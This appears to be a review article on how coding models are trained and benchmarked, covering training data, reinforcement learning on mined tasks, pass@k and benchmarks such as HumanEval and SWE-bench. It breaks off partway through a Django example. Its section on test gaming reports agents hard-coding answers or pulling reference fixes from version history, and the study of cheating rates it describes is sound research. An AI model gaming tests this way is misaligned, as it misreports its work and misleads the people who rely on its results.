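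Fujii and colleagues tested machine-written training data more directly, though in pre-training code rather than in requests with answers. The model scored 39.5 on HumanEval when all the Python in the mix was filtered human code, 41.2 when half of it had been rewritten for style, and 48.6 when all of it had. If each rewritten file had helped equally, the half-and-half mix would have scored about 44. The human-written code may have diluted the new style, or the model may need to see mostly one style before it adopts it.

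### From flawed data to flawed output

Few experiments test whether a particular flaw in training code leads a model to write code with the same flaw. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers selected from 2,298 search results. It sorts the faults of generated code into eight groups, including incorrect results, weak security and poor readability, and describes 12 recurring links between faults in training data and faults in output.

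The best-supported finding is that filtering code, rewriting it or changing the mixture of training data can alter the quality of what a model writes. Controlled experiments such as SwallowCode have shown this, at least in the settings that researchers tried.

For many individual flaws in generated code, the evidence linking them to training data is an association. He and colleagues illustrate this with `urllib2`, a library that Python 3 removed. Old training files use it, and models sometimes write new code that uses it. The training files are a likely cause, but a prompt that contains old code could have the same effect. To tell which is responsible, a researcher would have to train one model with the `urllib2` files and one without, and give both the same prompts. He and colleagues write that few studies isolate one property of a dataset in this way.

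Studies could also enter the review without any causal analysis, because He and colleagues scored each paper out of 16, kept those with at least 10, and gave causal analysis only 2 points. The review's project page, SYSUSELab's *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), went online in April and describes 18 "propagation mechanisms", with evidence that increasingly traces failures to their "root causes" in the training data. The current version of the review has 12 "relationship families" and calls training data one contributor among several, wording that fits the evidence better.

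A common flaw can also do little harm. *Data preparation and quality for code-centric generative software engineering tasks* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 studies and lists noise, redundancy and imbalance among the common problems of code datasets. But when Fujii and colleagues removed the tenth of their files that didn't compile, the HumanEval score rose by one point and the HumanEval+ score fell slightly.

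### Small models and short programs

It is unclear how much of this applies to the agents that programmers use in December 2026, partly because the models studied were small. Fujii and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak starting model, because models near the frontier already did so well on these tests that extra data would give only marginal gains. A 17-point improvement in an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence of what the same data would do for a much stronger one.

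A more serious problem is that HumanEval tests short, self-contained functions, and SwallowCode's second rewrite made the training code self-contained too. A coding agent instead has to find out what a project already contains and call functions that other people wrote in other files. Training on code without outside dependencies might make a model worse at this, and HumanEval wouldn't measure the difference.

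OpenCoder's results suggest that the concern is real. Before post-training, its 8-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on HumanEval, 66.5% to 61.6%. But it lost on BigCodeBench, which is somewhat more realistic because programs have to call a variety of outside libraries. The scores there were 40.5% to 45.8% overall and 9.5% to 16.2% on the hard subset. The two models differ in more than their data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

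*On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion* describes training the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenCoder on another billion tokens of code from whole repositories to extend its context window from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Different ways of preparing the repositories gave similar results. Most of the improvement in code completion came from adapting the model to a new setting for how it represents positions in a long text.

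Fujii and colleagues tested their models before any post-training, to keep its effects separate from those of the data. After pre-training, developers of coding agents also train them with rewards on many programming tasks, which could widen or close a gap left by pre-training.

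## Training on execution feedback: how coding agents are made

Training with rewards builds on what a model learned in pre-training, so better pre-training still helps. Cursor, which makes a code editor that includes an agent, built its Composer 2 model by continuing the pre-training of Kimi K2.5, an open model, on code-heavy data and then training it with rewards on programming tasks. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the loss during the continued pre-training led to better results after the training with rewards.

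Training with rewards needs many tasks that a program can grade, whereas pre-training needs only text. Model developers get most of these tasks from the history of real software projects.

### From a repository to a task

Suppose a project's search function omitted customers with double-barrelled names, and a maintainer merged a pull request that fixed the bug and added two tests. To make a training task from this, a developer restores the version just before the fix and puts it in a container, a package that also holds the libraries and tools the project needs, so that it runs the same way on any machine. The agent gets the container, a terminal and the original complaint as its task, and works until it stops or hits a limit. The harness then adds the two tests, which the agent hasn't seen, runs the project's test suite and turns the results into a reward.

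The two new tests are fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Most of the project's older tests are pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and should still pass after it. They catch an agent that fixes the search but breaks the login page. Before adding a task to the training set, its builder runs the tests with and without the gold patch, here the maintainer's own fix, to confirm this behavior.

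The simplest reward is 1 if all these tests pass and 0 otherwise. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gave partial credit. Its reward is the fraction of target tests that pass, or zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. An agent that passes four of five target tests and breaks nothing gets 0.8, while an agent that passes all five but breaks one old feature gets 0.

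### Getting tasks by the thousand

Old projects are hard to run because they depend on particular versions of compilers and libraries, and their instructions are often out of date. *EnvAgent* (2026) tested whether agents could build working environments for 54 open-source projects and research programs. Codex and Claude Code succeeded on 23.5 of them on average. A system designed for the task succeeded on 43.5, but its developers also wrote the benchmark.

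The most direct way to get tasks is to mine past pull requests. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started with 29.5 million of them. Of these, 8.6 million changed tests, and about 806,000 of those also had a linked issue (a written report of the problem) to serve as the task text. Dropping less active projects left 584,000 pull requests. An agent then tried to install each project and run its tests, which produced about 41,000 tasks with at least one fail-to-pass test. The researchers removed tasks with unclear descriptions, ran the rest three times, and discarded any whose results changed between runs. This left 32,079 tasks in 20 languages, roughly one for every 900 of the original pull requests.

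Installation and testing removed about 93% of the 584,000 tasks. The researchers accepted part of that loss to save computation, giving the agent one try per project, and about a fifth of projects succeeded. On a trial set of 103 tasks, ten tries instead of one raised the success rate from 27% to 63% in the best configuration. The model calls for all 21,692 projects cost about $1,900, but building the containers took about 26,400 hours of machine time.

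The task text is a weaker point. Badertdinov and colleagues asked three language models whether each issue was clear enough to act on, and kept a task only if all three judged that it was. They tested their prompt with one of these models on issues that people had already labelled. When the model called an issue unclear, it was right 83% of the time, but it caught only about a tenth of the unclear issues. Using three models should catch more of them, though probably far from all.

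Some tests also call functions by names that the task text never mentions, so a correct solution fails. Fujii and colleagues dropped MBPP because of the same problem. The researchers had a model label tasks with faults like this, and the labels appear to be useful. With three tries per task, a Gemini model solved 34% of the tasks labelled clean and 4% of a similar set labelled faulty.

Many projects have too few tests to mine, so *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write them. One agent builds the container, another reads the pull request and writes tests for it, and a third writes the task text after reading the tests, so that it can mention any function names they require. This produced 100,000 tasks from 6 million pull requests to Python projects. The pipeline discards any test that the human fix fails, which catches some bad tests. Four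 PhD students checked 100 of the tasks and found 94 valid. With a sample of that size, the share of faulty tasks in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%, or 3,000 to 12,000 tasks.

Another method is to plant bugs. SWE-smith starts with a working project and changes the code until some tests fail, and the agent then has to fix it. One container can be used for hundreds of these tasks, whereas mining for the first SWE-rebench gave about two per project. Planted bugs are less varied, however. Zhao and colleagues sorted the bugs in several sets by type and found that SWE-smith's were disproportionately logic errors, such as a wrong condition, and that few were the mismatches between parts of a program that are common in large projects.

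Other 2026 sets include a ten-language set from *MEnvAgent* (2026) and OpenSWE, from *daVinci-Env* (2026). The table's figures for the four oldest sets come from Zhao and colleagues.

| Task set | Method | Tasks | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | past pull requests | 2,400 | 11 |
| R2E-Gym | past changes, with generated tests | 4,600 | 10 |
| SWE-smith | planted bugs | 50,000 | 128 |
| SWE-rebench | past pull requests | 7,500 | 3,500 |
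| MEnvData-SWE (2026) | real projects, built by agents | 3,005 | 942 |
| SWE-rebench V2 (2026) | past pull requests | 32,079 | 3,617 |
| OpenSWE (2026) | real projects, built by agents | 45,320 | 12,800 |
| Scale-SWE (2026) | past pull requests, with generated tests | 100,000 | 5,200 |

Zhao and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of training task sets. They had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3.2, attempt tasks from each set, kept only the attempts that passed all the tests, and trained a smaller model to imitate them. Before this training, the smaller model solved 22.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports. It solved 54.8% after training on SWE-Gym, 54.6% on SWE-smith and 64.0% on their own set, Scale-SWE.

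They conclude that realistic tasks are worth more than a large number of synthetic ones. That may be right, but Scale-SWE and SWE-Gym both consist of real tasks, and Scale-SWE is also larger and more varied. Training on any of the three sets produced most of the improvement, which suggests that good examples of an agent at work mattered more than where the tasks came from.

### Rewards with a group baseline

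Unlike imitation of passing attempts, reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, including the failures. Together AI trained DeepSWE-Preview with reinforcement learning alone in 2025, starting from the open model Qwen3-32B and using about 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks. The run took six days on 64 GPUs. DeepSWE is also the name of an unrelated benchmark, discussed below.

A common version of the method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), compares attempts at the same task with each other. Say the model tries a task eight times and two attempts pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus that average, so each pass gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the passing attempts, in proportion to 0.75, and lowers the probability of those in the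 failures, in proportion to 0.25. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58.)

The average is the baseline. Without it, failures would have no effect, and a task on which all eight attempts passed would change the model as much as any other, although the model has nothing to learn from it. With the baseline, all eight advantages are zero when every attempt passes or every attempt fails, so the model learns most from tasks of medium difficulty. If each attempt has a 25% chance of passing, 90% of groups of eight will contain both passes and failures. If the chance is 3%, only 22% will. This is a good reason to filter out tasks that are unsolvable or too easy, as the OpenSWE team did. Partial credit also helps, because an attempt that passes three of the target tests gets a higher reward than one that passes only one, even if neither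 solves the task.

An agent may take a hundred steps and receive a single reward at the end, so training reinforces every step in a passing attempt equally, including the ones that wasted time. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this among the main difficulties, along with the expense of running so many attempts and flaky tests, which pass or fail at random. In the example above, if a flaky test failed one of the two good attempts, that attempt's advantage would fall from 0.75 to −0.125, and training would discourage a correct solution.

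A reward for passing also gives an agent no reason to be quick. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, noticed that one of Cognition's models was overthinking and checking its own work too much during this kind of training. For SWE-2, Cognition used the reward

*R* = *S* − λₑ*C*,

where *S* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and λₑ sets how much cost counts at each level of effort that a user can select. Suppose two attempts pass, and the penalty is 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. They earn 0.9 and 0.7, and training favours the cheaper route.

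### What developers disclosed in 2026

Cognition published scores for SWE-2 alongside those of Kimi K3, the open model it started from. Mehta and colleagues at the training-data company Surge AI did the same for Kimi K2.7 Code, a smaller open model that they trained with rewards on only 1,700 tasks. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 → SWE-2 | Kimi K2.7 Code, before → after |
|---|---|---|
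| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 → 50.0 | |
| SWE-Bench Pro | | 60.1 → 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (version 1.1 for SWE-2) | 68.5 → 73.0 | 31.0 → 43.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 → 92.8 | 67.4 → 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | | 1.4 → 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 → 27.3 | 0.0 → 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | | 5.0 → 25.0 |

SWE-2 gained 4.5 to 5.8 points on each benchmark, although Kimi K3 had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning on code. SWE-2 was still far behind the best models on Terminal-Bench 4, where GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. The smaller model gained more, probably in part because it started from a lower score.

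These are companies' accounts of their own products, and they rarely include ablations. For SWE-2, Cognition changed the reward, tripled the number of training environments, added extra instructions for the model to follow, and made its marking programs harder to fool, so we can't tell from the scores before and after which of these helped. Cognition also reports that SWE-2 at medium effort takes 58% fewer turns than its predecessor, SWE-1.7, on FrontierCode 1.1 Main. The cost penalty is an obvious explanation, but SWE-2 was also built from a different and much larger model. Mehta and colleagues offer clearer evidence of what caused their gains. They used reinforcement learning alone and tested on six benchmarks from outside their training data, with three different harnesses, so the training was very likely the cause.

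*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on that model, describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, Kimi first trained nine models, one for each combination of three kinds of task and three levels of effort, and gave a reward of −1 to any attempt that exceeded its token allowance. It then trained a single model to match all nine. Different groups of tasks used different harness configurations, which should make the model less dependent on any one of them.

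The scale is much larger than in the academic projects. Training and evaluation together used 51 million sandboxes, the isolated machines in which agents run their commands, created from 1.5 million stored images. A sandbox can be idle for 98% of the time it exists while the model produces its next command, so Kimi built a system that pauses idle sandboxes.

*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another open model, describes more than 10,000 environments built from real issues and pull requests in nine languages. The developers produced terminal tasks through a separate pipeline. The environment count is hard to compare with Kimi's figure, which is a count of images and includes those used for evaluation.

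Kimi (2026) warns that its K3 model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it meets a small problem or an ambiguous request, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks.

### Test gaming

An agent can earn the reward without doing the task. In the double-barrelled names example, it could add a line that returns the right record whenever the search is for "Smith-Jones", or look through the project's version history for the maintainer's fix. These tricks are forms of test gaming, which researchers often call reward hacking. Training reinforces them as well as real solutions because both earn the same reward.

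The group baseline makes gaming a bigger problem on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and one gamed attempt passes, the gamed attempt gets an advantage of 0.875. If five of the honest attempts also pass, all six passing attempts get 0.25. This makes faulty tasks especially harmful. When the tests require something the task text never mentions, honest attempts fail, and only gaming or a lucky guess gets a reward.

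*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case of this at Poolside, a company that trains code models. Over one weekend, a training run's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump. The agent had learned to find the reference solution in the project's later history, which was still in the containers. Gains across several benchmarks, like those of Mehta and colleagues, are more reassuring, although a trick that works on all of them would produce the same gains.

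The rate of gaming can be measured as a share of all attempts or only of those that pass. If a model makes 1,000 attempts, 100 pass, and 60 of those passes involved cheating, the rate is 6% of attempts or 60% of passes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses passes, because a model that fails every test would otherwise look perfectly honest. Gaming can be very common by that measure. Cursor judged that one model had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro rather than working them out.

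ImpossibleBench detects gaming by changing the tests so that they contradict the task, so any pass must be a cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trains four open models on the verdicts of a leaky checker. It also runs a strict checker on the same code, with no effect on the reward, to measure how many of the passes are real.

Models differ in how readily they learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models got much better at exploits they had not seen, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat. Qwen models did so only when the prompt asked them to. Teaching a model good values first may not prevent cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave the smaller GPT-OSS model character training,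 which tries to instil rules or values, and then rewarded it on coding tasks where it could cheat. The character-trained versions still cheated on ImpossibleBench.

Developers therefore spend much of their effort on closing loopholes. Zhao and colleagues run a script that deletes everything in the version history after the task's starting point, and the containers in *SWE-Master* (2026) also restrict what an agent can do with that history. In Kimi's web development tasks, a project gets zero if it fails to build or its result is faked. Cognition uses earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its marking programs, but this may miss loopholes that only a stronger model would find. Poolside also removed the version history, but when its team then read samples of the agent's work, they found several other ways the agent was gaming the tasks.

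## Benchmarks of short programs

Benchmarks grade finished models much as training rewards them, by running their code against tests. In the oldest ones still in use, the model writes a single short Python function for each problem. OpenAI released HumanEval with Codex in July 2021, and a Google team released MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) a month later.

### From prompt to tests

A HumanEval task gives the model the first line of a function, a description and usually an example or two. This invented one follows the same pattern:

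```python
def count_long(words: list, n: int):
    """Return how many of the words have more than n letters.
    >>> count_long(["tea", "coffee"], 4)
    1
    """
```

HumanEval gives the model the start of a function, and the model writes the body. Codex tended to keep going and write more functions, so the grading program cut it off when it began a new one. The program then runs the function in a sandbox on tests not shown to the model, an average of 7.7 per problem, and counts it as correct only if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 problems by hand because GitHub, the source of Codex's training data, already contained solutions to many published exercises. The problems vary a lot in difficulty. The largest Codex model had a 90% chance of writing a correct function to add one to every number in a list, but a 0.5% chance for one that unscrambles a string whose letters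 had been rotated in groups of three.

Running the code also avoids penalising a correct program for being written differently from the reference solution. Chen and colleagues tried BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share, and found that wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, a set of 974 problems written by crowd workers, each with a short description, a solution and three tests. The median solution is five lines long, and 500 of the problems are set aside for testing. Unlike HumanEval, MBPP puts its tests in the prompt, so the model can see what its code has to pass. One problem asks for a function that checks whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on). Its tests include only one Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function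 that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues found few cases like this, and the model solved only three fewer problems when shown one test instead of three.

Weak tests were a bigger problem. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a string. No test string contained the letter more than twice, so functions that deleted every occurrence passed. Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 of the problems. The model solved 33 of them under the original tests but 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of its apparent solutions were wrong.

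The wording of the tasks also affected the results. The researchers checked and edited part of the dataset to remove ambiguities and odd function signatures, which left 426 problems. On 100 problems in both versions, their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited ones.

### Estimating pass@k

Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. Their largest model solved 59.6% of the test problems by this measure, although only about one attempt in six was correct. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests.

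If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the true pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Nobody knows *p*, so the tester has the model make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and counts the number *c* that pass. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of these attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those groups contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is the estimate:

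pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. The estimated probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

A tempting shortcut is to put *c*/*n* in place of *p*, which gives 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. That would be correct if the model's true success rate were exactly 30%. But the tester only knows that three of ten attempts passed, and the errors in that estimate don't cancel out. Suppose the true rate really is 30%, so that the true pass@5 is 0.83. Ten attempts will produce three successes on some occasions and one or five on others:

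| Successes in 10 attempts | Formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, the formula gives 0.83 and the shortcut gives 0.76. The shortcut is low because 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* flattens as *p* rises, so underestimating *p* lowers the result by more than overestimating it raises it. The formula is unbiased because any particular group of *k* attempts contains only failures with probability exactly (1 − *p*)^*k*, and averaging over all groups doesn't change that.

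Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still gave scores that were too low when *n* was more than five times *k*. A developer who used it could get a better score just by making more attempts, and the number of attempts varies in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that the StarCoder team made 200 attempts per problem with open models and 20 with models it reached through a paid service.

At *k* = 1, both methods reduce to *c*/*n*. Most developers report only pass@1, and some use a single attempt per problem in which the model always picks the most probable token. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) takes this single-attempt approach on HumanEval+.

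A high pass@k for a large *k* can be misleading. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists scores for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, of 47.0% at *k* = 1, 74.9% at *k* = 10 and 92.1% at *k* = 100. A programmer could benefit from having a hundred answers only with tests good enough to pick out a correct one. Varied answers also help more when *k* is large. For one small Codex model, the best temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it increases) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

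### EvalPlus and the missing tests

In the invented task above, an answer that counts words with *n* or more letters would be wrong, but it would pass the example, because neither word has exactly four letters. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found the same weakness throughout HumanEval and built EvalPlus to fix it. Their expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, keeps the 164 problems and raises the average number of tests from 9.6 to 764. (They count more of the original tests than Chen and colleagues did.)

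To produce tests for each problem, the researchers showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing inputs, and asked it for about 30 difficult new inputs. A program then made about 1,000 more by small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. For 83 of the problems, the researchers wrote conditions that an input must meet so that, for example, a function that expects positive numbers never receives a negative one. The correct output for each input is whatever the reference solution returns.

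This only works if the reference solution is right, and 18 of HumanEval's were wrong. One, which checks whether a date is valid, rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests had caught this. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions.

One typical error the new tests caught was in ChatGPT's function for returning the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The output happened to be sorted for the original test inputs, but it isn't when both lists are 6, 8, 1.

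The extra tests lowered almost every score and changed some rankings:

| Model (2023) | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4 | 76.2 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2 | 64.6 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3 | 67.1 |

The two open models had scored the same as ChatGPT or lower, but both now scored higher. Most of the effect came from a few well-chosen tests. Liu and colleagues also made a reduced version with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full set.

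### BigCodeBench and real libraries

Most programs depend on external libraries, but HumanEval answers need little beyond Python itself. BigCodeBench tests whether a model can use such libraries. Human annotators worked with GPT-4 to write its 1,140 tasks, which cover 139 libraries in seven areas such as networking and visualisation (*An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises*, 2024). The average task involves 2.8 libraries (*Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI*, 2026), and 63% of tasks use at least one library for computation (*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2026). For example, a task might ask for a function that reads a table of sales, fits a trend line and returns a chart.

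Unit tests still grade the code, and most users report pass@1. Each prompt has two versions. Complete gives the model code to continue, with a structured description inside it, and Instruct gives the request in ordinary language.

BigCodeBench tests knowledge of which functions a library offers, what arguments they take and what they return. OpenCoder's 8-billion-parameter model scored 26 points lower on BigCodeBench than on the easier HumanEval. But each BigCodeBench task still requires only a single function and uses popular public libraries, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can work out how an unfamiliar private project is organised.

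### Contest problems with dates

HumanEval and MBPP have been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on their answers. LiveCodeBench records when each problem was first published, so testers can avoid this by scoring a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, mainly on LeetCode and AtCoder (*CodeElo*, 2025). The paper that introduced it, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), reports signs of contamination and of possible overfitting to HumanEval. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies with new experiments, cites the drop in GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's scores on LeetCode problems released after their training data ended. Such a drop could also mean that the newer problems were harder, so it is stronger evidence of contamination when models with later training data don't show it.

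Dated scoring has drawbacks. Two models with different training dates get different sets of problems, unless the tester uses only problems newer than both. Many developers don't disclose when their training data ends. The benchmark also needs a constant supply of new problems. The latest version of LiveCodeBench has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025. Kadam could still test Google's Gemma 4, whose training data ends in January 2025, on the last few months of problems, but had none new enough for Claude Opus 5.5.

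Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, built a harder version of LiveCodeBench from 584 problems from the contest site Codeforces and international student competitions. They left out LeetCode problems because they considered them too easy and too likely to be in training data. They collected each problem during its contest, before anyone had published a solution.

Zheng and colleagues also used the contest organisers' own tests, which expert testers strengthen until they catch every known wrong or slow solution. Programs must finish within a time limit. One of their examples, a problem from AtCoder, asks for the fewest changes that would make a short string of 0s and 1s appear inside a longer one. With strings of up to a million digits, checking every position could take 250 billion comparisons, far too many for the three-second limit. The solution is to recast the problem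 so that a fast Fourier transform can do the counting. A correct but slow program gets no credit, whereas it would usually pass on HumanEval.

Problems are rated for difficulty on the scale that Codeforces uses for its contestants, so a contestant rated 2,400 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2,400. In June 2025, the best model in the study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83% of the easy problems (rated up to 2,000), 53% of the medium ones (up to 3,000) and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2,116 put it in the top 1.5% of human contestants. Models did best on problems that depend on known techniques and worst on those that need an original observation. Zheng and colleagues compared failed answers from another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with those of similarly rated humans and found that most of the model's mistakes were in its ideas rather than in how it carried them out.

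Such ratings also depend on how many attempts the model gets. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes how NVIDIA rated a 30-billion-parameter model on 40 Codeforces contests using LiveCodeBench Pro's problems and grading. NVIDIA allowed up to eight submissions per problem and adjusted for the penalty that contestants receive for wrong ones.

### Speed and other languages

Most of these benchmarks don't reward speed once the code passes its tests, but several research benchmarks do. EffiBench compares the running time of a model's code with that of a human solution, and in its original results GPT-4's code took 3.12 times as long on average. Mercury gives more credit for faster solutions. EvalPerf uses 121 tasks with inputs large enough to expose slow code.

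Kadam relied mainly on EvalPerf's score based on instruction counts because running times are noisy. In one measurement Kadam cites, the same program's running time varied by about 12% between runs, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%. Across thirteen current models, the EvalPerf score was only weakly correlated (0.22) with the number of new contest problems a model solved. Claude Opus 5.5 and the much weaker Gemma 4 31B both scored 78.1. Researchers who study efficiency still use these benchmarks, but Kadam did not find them among the most common in this year's model launches.

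Other benchmarks extend the short-function format to more languages. MultiPL-E contains translated problems from HumanEval and MBPP and covers 18 languages. *PolyCodeEval* (2026) covers several languages and includes work on whole repositories as well as single functions. *PolyCodeEval*'s list of representative benchmarks as of September 2026 still includes HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which are all limited to Python.

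### Scores in 2026

The last public problem set for LiveCodeBench Pro covers July to September 2025, so Kadam had to collect new problems to score models on recent ones. Kadam applied the benchmark's method to 155 Codeforces problems from contests held after 1 July 2026. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved on the first attempt.

| Model | HumanEval+ | New contest problems |
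|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3 | 21.9 |

Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B are level on HumanEval+ but 42 points apart on the new problems. Contamination may have raised some of the HumanEval+ scores. The test is also too easy to separate the two models, since both solve all but a few of its problems. On the new problems, the other strong closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, scored at least 66.8%, and the leading open models scored between 41% and 62%.

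Kadam concludes that HumanEval+, MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests) and the last LiveCodeBench release are now useful only for comparing new results with older ones. Developers launching leading models in 2026 mostly report results on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, which test agents on longer tasks. Saturation is common outside programming too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

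The same paper tests whether a saturated benchmark can still be useful, using tasks that the three best earlier models had all solved. Another model compared pairs of successful transcripts from these tasks. The comparisons predicted how well newer models would do on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assumed the newer models were no better than earlier ones. The method badly underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Its coding transcripts came from agents doing longer tasks, so it may not work as well on five-line functions.

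### Why developers of small models still use them

Small models score so low on the harder benchmarks that a real improvement is hard to tell from chance. In Kadam's tests, the three open models in the table above solved only 10% to 18% of DeepSWE and 3% to 5% of Terminal-Bench 4.0. HumanEval+ can still show improvement, at least for models that score below about 90%.

Short tasks are also convenient during model development. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) uses HumanEval because its prompts are short and don't involve other files. A model fresh from pre-training can attempt HumanEval because it has learned to continue half-written functions, whereas an agent benchmark would first require it to follow instructions and use tools. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses HumanEval, EvalPlus and MBPP to study pre-training, and Fujii and colleagues used HumanEval to compare training data.

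Small differences in HumanEval scores need care because one problem is worth 0.6 points. Formatting can also affect scores. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), several models wrote otherwise correct functions that crashed because they contained characters Python doesn't accept. The researchers removed the characters before running the tests. A team that left them in would report lower scores for the same models.

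### What a short task leaves out

These benchmarks test whether a model can write a short program from a complete description. The prompt gives the function's name, its inputs and usually some examples, and the answer doesn't depend on code elsewhere in a project. BigCodeBench solutions do use outside code, because they call libraries, and contest problems require much harder reasoning, but in both the prompt still states the whole task.

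Programmers often have to work out what a request means before writing code. The 16-point gain Austin and colleagues got by editing the problems suggests that a model's success can depend heavily on someone having already clarified the request. A benchmark of clear requests doesn't test whether a model would notice an ambiguous one and ask about it, or how it would cope with a large existing project.

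The tests don't check whether other people could maintain the code or, as with the customer search earlier, whether it is safe, so passing such a benchmark is a reasonable minimum for a coding model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B had almost the same HumanEval+ scores, but on DeepSWE, where an agent has to change an existing project, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75% of the tasks and Gemma 4 31B solved 16%.

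## Benchmarks of changes to real software projects

With SWE-bench, released in 2023, researchers began testing models on existing projects instead of single functions. Its tasks come from merged pull requests to 12 open-source Python projects, limited to those that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Developers later built the training tasks described above in much the same way.

The model is given the issue and the project as it stood just before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a task counts as solved only if all the hidden tests pass, both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass.

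### A username with an invisible ending

One of the tasks, django__django-11099, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against this pattern:

```
^[\w.@+-]+$
```

The square brackets list the allowed characters, which are letters, digits, the underscore and four punctuation marks. The plus sign after them means "one or more". The `^` matches the start of the text and the `$` matches the end, but in Python `$` also matches just before a final line break. Somebody could therefore register as `alice` plus an invisible line break, and Django would treat this as a different user from `alice`.

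The maintainers fixed the bug by changing the last symbol:

```
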